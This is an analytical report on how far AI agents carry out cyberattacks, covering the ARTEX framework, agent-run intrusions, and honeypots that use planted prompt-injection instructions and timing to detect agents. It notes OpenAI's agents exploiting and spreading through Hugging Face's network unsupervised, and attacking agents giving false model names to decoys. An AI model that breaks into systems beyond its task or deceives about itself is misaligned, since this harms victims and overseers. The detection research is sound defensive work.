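Many attackers in 2026 used free agents made for penetration testers instead of building their own. The best known is ARTEX. A developer called "Autumn-27" released it in July, and attackers were using it by August, according to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026). The developer withdrew it on 8 October, but copies are still available.

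An ARTEX user types a goal in ordinary language, and a group of agents turns it into commands and runs them. The FBI wrote that this requires "minimal human interaction beyond initial objective setting". Some intrusions went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. In one campaign, attackers took the personal information of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions.

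The FBI's account of another ARTEX campaign exists in two versions. In one, a compromise affecting customers of ConnectWise's cloud backup service "enabled access" to more than 2,250 other organisations' accounts. In the text reprinted in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), it led to "attempted sign-ins" to the same number. Access on that scale would be a very large breach, but attempted sign-ins might have compromised nobody.

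On 5 December the FBI issued a broader warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), about "largely automated" attacks. The FBI uses "super intelligence" to mean AI, as the Trump administration has ordered agencies to do (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). ThreatRoundup's summary of news coverage, *FBI* (2026), stressed that people still pick the targets and supervise the attacks.

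ARTEX can work with little supervision, but an operator may still watch it and step in, so we can't infer from its design how many of the attacks were unattended. Google saw attackers use similar tools, including one called CAIRN in an intrusion against the US aerospace sector, but described the tools as automating separate steps.

The human role is clearer in a ransomware case from August, when the Aurora group used the agent in Cursor, a coding tool, against ten targets. According to The Hacker News' *Aurora Ransomware Operators Use Cursor AI in Attacks Against 10 Targets* (2026), the agent started only after it received login credentials or an existing route into the network. Aurora's agent was therefore human-directed, because it did not have to break in by itself.

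A single operator could also run many attacks at once. *China-Linked Hackers Targeted Governments Across Asia. We Hacked Their Infrastructure*, by the security company VULONE, describes one person who used agents to run 66 operations in 16 days, about four a day, and reached 48 systems. VULONE attributes the operations to a China-linked operator whose server was exposed to the internet, which is hard to reconcile with the title's claim that VULONE hacked it. The pace suggests that the operator delegated most of the work, but someone was still launching the operations.

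Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied another attacker whose agent accidentally published its own files by starting a file server in the wrong folder. The agent ran on the Chinese model DeepSeek. The files included session logs, which showed the agent looking for flaws, downloading public exploit code and trying it on targets. The mistake suggests loose supervision, because someone checking each command would probably have caught it. Unit 42 described attempted exploits, which don't show that the agent broke into any system.

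In November, Unit 42 described several more campaigns in which agents automated intrusions across different kinds of systems. Dekel and Fakterman (2026) noted in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* that the agents relied on standard tools and left distinctive traces. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Used to Automate Exploitation and Data Theft Across Multiple Victims* (2026), Anthropic had reported "autonomous" operations in September, in which attackers used Claude for scouting, exploitation and data theft against multiple victims. As with GTG-1002, "autonomous" does not rule out a person approving important steps.

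Palo Alto Networks, VULONE, GreyNoise and Google all sell defences against attacks like these, so they benefit when the attacks sound new and alarming. As with Anthropic, this incentive casts more doubt on labels such as "AI-orchestrated" than on specific details such as Unit 42's session logs.

### Why there were several "firsts"

Within about a year, Anthropic, Hugging Face and Google each presented a case as unprecedented. The claims don't contradict each other because they are about different things.

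Anthropic called GTG-1002 the "first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign". That wording leaves room for earlier unreported campaigns and for people approving the main steps. Hugging Face made the more modest claim that the July intrusion was unlike anything it had handled before because an agent carried it out from start to finish.

Google's claim in November was about threat actors using AI to find and exploit flaws with no human in the loop. CyberScoop's headline called this "the first fully automated AI cyberattack", which is wrong if accidents count. Four months earlier, OpenAI's agents had found and exploited flaws at Hugging Face with nobody directing them, then spread through its network and copied its code.

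## How common are attacks by AI agents?

Nobody knows what share of cyberattacks AI agents carry out. The closest measurement comes from an experiment with decoy servers, which detected about one possible agent per million attack attempts up to December 2025. That figure predates the attacks of 2026 and mostly reflects crude attacks on poorly protected machines. AI companies and security firms have published other numbers that suggest growth, but these are counts of different things, such as banned accounts or newly exploited flaws.

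### Palisade's decoy servers

In 2024 the research group Palisade set up honeypots to find out whether AI agents were among the attackers that constantly probe the internet. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2025) explains how the honeypots worked.

Each honeypot imitated a badly protected server that accepts logins over SSH, the standard way to run commands on a remote computer. Palisade ran them at 10 internet addresses in several countries. To attract attackers, it used web addresses that hinted at government defence work and got the honeypots listed on search engines that hackers use to find exposed machines.

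Palisade then planted instructions in the login message, in the output of common commands and in some files. One was to enter a made-up command followed by the name of the first US president. Scripted bots would ignore the instructions, so Palisade counted any attacker that followed them as a "potential" AI agent.

A curious person might also follow the instructions, so Palisade timed the replies. Its own test agents, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, typically replied within 1.7 seconds, while people need several seconds to read and type. Palisade counted an attacker as "confirmed" if it followed the instructions this quickly. Speed alone could not identify an AI agent, since most scripted bots were just as fast. In one session the attacker followed the instructions but often took more than ten seconds between commands, and Reworr and Volkov thought it was probably a person.

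Palisade has published running totals at several points:

| Date | Attack attempts | Potential agents | Potential agents per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 800,000 | 6 | 7.5 |
| January 2025 | 8,130,731 | 8 | 1.0 |
| December 2025 | 16,629,593 | 14 | 0.8 |

The December figures come from the project's public dashboard, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*. Three of the 14 potential agents were confirmed, which is about one confirmed agent per 5.5 million attempts.

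Palisade recorded six detections in the first 800,000 attempts, two in the next 7.3 million and six in the 8.5 million after that. These numbers are too small for the falling rate to show that agents became rarer, because a single attacker can create or hide a trend. Ten of the 14 detections came from three internet addresses, two of which are almost identical and probably belong to the same operator. None of those ten passed the timing test.

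### What the honeypots could miss

Palisade counted attempts rather than attackers. One address made 156,368 attempts, about 11,000 times as many as all the potential agents combined. A script that guesses passwords all day adds thousands of attempts, while an agent that logs in once adds one, so agents would almost certainly make up a larger share of attackers than of attempts.

Weakly protected SSH servers also attract attackers who have little reason to pay for an LLM, because a script can guess the passwords for almost no money. Reworr and Volkov acknowledged that their decoys might not capture methods used against better-protected targets. The GTG-1002 and PaperCut attackers, for example, would have had little reason to visit a decoy SSH server.

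Nobody has measured how often Palisade's tests are wrong. If something other than an agent followed the hidden instructions in just one of every million attempts, there would be about 17 false detections, more than the 14 detections Palisade found.

The tests could also miss agents that ignore the planted text or never come across it. Palisade based its time limit on GPT-4o, and many newer models spend longer reasoning before they act, so an agent might fail the timing test and remain classed as "potential". The true number of agents that visited the decoys could therefore be higher or lower than 14.

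A later paper, *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026), gives some idea of how newer models react to planted instructions. The researchers put a message on a decoy server asking attacking agents to report which model they were running. In 30 test attacks, no agent correctly named its model. The researchers examined the agents' reasoning in 21 of these attacks. In all 21, the agent recognised the message as a prompt injection, and in 12 it also concluded that the server was a trap.

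But the agents sent 27 replies, which were blank or contained false names. Palisade's test needs only a response, so it might still catch some of these agents, though it's unclear how many.

Pasquini and colleagues also built decoys that work without tricking the agent into following a stray instruction. For example, a decoy might hand over passwords only to a visitor that names its model and writes a note explaining the request, so an agent seeking the passwords fills in the form. The researchers used the stated name and the writing style to pick the right model out of 15 about 90 percent of the time. When they told agents to lie about their names, they could still identify the model from writing style alone in 77 percent of the attacks where the agent lied.

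Every attacker in these experiments was an AI agent, so the results measure how well the decoys distinguish between AI models, but not how well they would pick out agents from millions of scripts and people. A small trial on the open internet has recorded real attacks, including one by an agent running a DeepSeek model, but the researchers describe such findings as "sparse" so far.

A large network of such decoys could eventually produce a better estimate. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) recommend that organisations already running honeypots start collecting data on agents, because policymakers "currently lack an empirical basis" for assessing the threat.

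### Other counts and what they measure

John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, said we can assume that "all threat actors are using AI in some capacity", according to ITPro. This could be consistent with Palisade's figure of one in a million, because Hultquist included hackers who only ask a chatbot to fix their code, while Palisade was looking for attacks in which a model chose the commands.

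Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each account a risk score based on the user's intent and skill, how much Claude could help, and the actual or possible damage. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first six months to 56 percent in the second.

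This figure is a share of the banned accounts that left enough detail to study. It leaves out attackers Anthropic missed and those who used another company's model. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

The risk score doesn't measure autonomy either. About 80 percent of the users had access to an agent, Claude Code, but most of them wanted help with preparations such as writing malware. Only 54 of the 832 used Claude to spread through a victim's network, and some of those may have asked only for advice.

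Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes attacks that were more autonomous. In most of its hacking cases, Claude carried out or coordinated the operation while people set the targets and reviewed the stolen data. In one case, a suspected affiliate of the extortion group ShinyHunters took login tokens belonging to more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, and agents did nearly all the work. But Anthropic picked these cases because they were notable and wrote that they "aren't typical misuse", so they don't show how often attacks are this autonomous.

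Google counted 22 zero-days that attackers exploited in August 2026, up from 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025, according to Otto. The increase is consistent with AI speeding up the search for flaws, but August was only one month. The count doesn't measure the number of attacks, since attackers may use one flaw against a single embassy or thousands of companies. It also includes flaws that people found without AI and leaves out attacks on patched flaws, such as exploit_agent's.

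Nobody has the data to calculate what share of attacks agents run. That would require counting both agent attacks and all attacks in the same representative sample, but AI companies see only the use of their own models, victims often can't recognise an agent, and honeypots attract only some attackers.

### Volume, harm and proof

Even a reliable count of attacks would be a poor measure of the damage. On 21 October 2026, developers patched two serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites. Hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, but Otto reported that most didn't work and were probably AI-generated. Counting them all as AI-assisted attacks would have exaggerated the danger.

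The serious activity was much smaller in scale. Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that China-linked hackers had compromised 24 firewalls, which led to a breach of a US government-linked network. The security company CYFIRMA found a suspected North Korean group slowly scanning 216 selected servers, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026).

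The same article shows how uncertain evidence of an agent can be. Unit 42 had reported that an attacker broke into a European government body through the PHP flaws and reached password data within two hours. It suspected an agent, partly because the attacker's commands split their output into labelled sections that a model could easily read. Unit 42 later withdrew its claim about the PHP flaws, but not its suspicion of an agent. The labels are weak evidence by themselves because ordinary scripts often print them too.

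Proof that an attacker used AI agents often depends on luck. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes an attacker who used about a dozen agents to write and test malware, and later stole data and deployed ransomware. Sophos, a security company with more than 625,000 customers, discovered the agents only because the attacker had left the development system on a device the company could examine. It found no AI in the malware itself, so a victim would have seen nothing unusual.

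Sophos concluded that AI-assisted attacks are probably more common than any security company can prove. It also wrote, around mid-2026, that fully autonomous campaigns were "unconfirmed at scale", and it considered GTG-1002 an anomaly. These findings are compatible because a person who gets help from AI leaves even less evidence than an agent working through a victim's network.

### The claim that AI drove 80 percent of ransomware

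The lack of good data also makes it easy to exaggerate. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the MIT Sloan School of Management, stated in April 2025 that AI was behind about 80 percent of ransomware attacks. It examined 2,811 attacks from 2023 and 2024 and attributed 2,272 of them to "AI-enabled" groups.

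The researchers classified groups rather than individual attacks. If they decided that a group used AI, they counted all of its attacks as AI-driven. LockBit alone contributed 815. By this method, if a gang used a chatbot once to edit a ransom note, all of its attacks would count as AI-driven.

The evidence that the groups used AI was also poor. For four of the five largest groups, the paper's table cites advisories from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. Kevin Beaumont, who also criticised Anthropic's GTG-1002 report, objected that CISA had never said these groups used AI. Without those four groups, the paper's figure would fall from 81 percent to 20 percent. The source for the fifth, Akira, is an article warning that it was "poised" to launch AI-driven attacks in 2025, after the period the paper covers. Without Akira as well, the figure would be 9 percent.

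The paper gives WannaCry and NotPetya as examples of AI-powered attacks, but both were scripted programs from 2017 that spread by themselves, like the Morris worm.

Beaumont called the findings almost complete nonsense, and Marcus Hutchins wrote that he laughed harder when he read the methods, according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*. Two of the paper's four authors worked for Safe Security, and Beaumont complained that the company was using the paper to promote its AI security product. After the criticism, MIT Sloan withdrew the paper and gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title, according to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*.

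### How far the sceptics are right

Beaumont argues more broadly that attackers don't need AI. *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes him as writing that the companies investigating break-ins still trace them to "the classics", such as stolen credentials and unpatched devices, and that "Generative AI ransomware is not a thing". Others agreed the danger was overstated. Sophos cites the security firm GuidePoint, which dismissed fears of "fully autonomous ransom-bots", and Recorded Future, which warned defenders against "overreacting to sci-fi scenarios".

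Beaumont's evidence shows how attackers get in, but not whether they are people or AI agents. The statistics record a login with a stolen password as credential misuse whether a person or an agent does it. Agents could therefore become common without changing the pattern he describes. His point is stronger as advice to defenders, because patching software and protecting passwords help against both.

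The Aurora group used an agent in its ransomware attacks in August 2026, which refutes the claim that AI ransomware doesn't exist. There is also evidence that agents can attack cheaply and on a large scale. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) describes a hacker who used agents to attack more than 1,200 websites from 25 September. The agents breached about 100 companies, including the tractor maker Deere, for about $5,000 in AI costs, or $50 per breach.

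According to Forlini, the hacker had no more work to do after starting the agents. If so, this was an unattended attack by a hostile hacker, and it had far more known victims than exploit_agent. But the account comes from security researchers, as reported by Reuters, and "breached" could mean anything from a single login to the theft of a company's data.

Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Forlini that autonomous attacks are becoming more common, mainly because the tools have improved, but she did not give a count. The growing list of cases supports her, although investigators are also looking harder for agents than they were a year ago, which may explain some of the growth. This evidence does not show that agents carry out most attacks, or even a large minority of them.

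The sceptics also point out that security companies profit from alarm, and the MIT paper is a good example of the problem. But the profit motive doesn't explain all the evidence, since Hugging Face had little to gain from reporting its own break-in.

### The British government's forecasts

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which doesn't sell security products, has published two forecasts. In January 2024 it predicted that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years, mainly by improving existing methods such as phishing and scouting targets. The early reports from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google describe this kind of use. For the reasons above, it is much harder to establish whether AI increased the total volume of attacks.

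The NCSC also expected the more sophisticated uses of AI to be limited to groups with good training data, expertise and resources. But by the summer of 2025, the criminal Anthropic calls GTG-2002 was using a commercial coding agent to extort organisations.

In May 2025 the NCSC judged that fully automated, end-to-end "advanced" attacks were unlikely before 2027 and that skilled people would still need to be involved. In British intelligence assessments, "unlikely" means a probability of roughly 25 to 35 percent. GTG-1002, four months later, was consistent with the forecast because it still depended on human operators.

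The forecast period ends in less than a month, and whether the forecast has held so far depends on what the NCSC meant by "advanced". The attack on 1,200 websites was highly automated, but it was a cheap, broad search for weak targets and failed more than 90 percent of the time. Exploit_agent is known to work unattended only as far as the break-in. It isn't clear that either counts as advanced in the NCSC's sense.

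The Hugging Face intrusion is harder to dismiss because a person who broke in as OpenAI's agents did would normally count as a skilled intruder, even if the individual techniques were mundane. But the break-in was an accident, and the NCSC was forecasting what hostile hackers would do. On the public evidence, that forecast has held, although by July 2026 the technology no longer required a skilled person's involvement.
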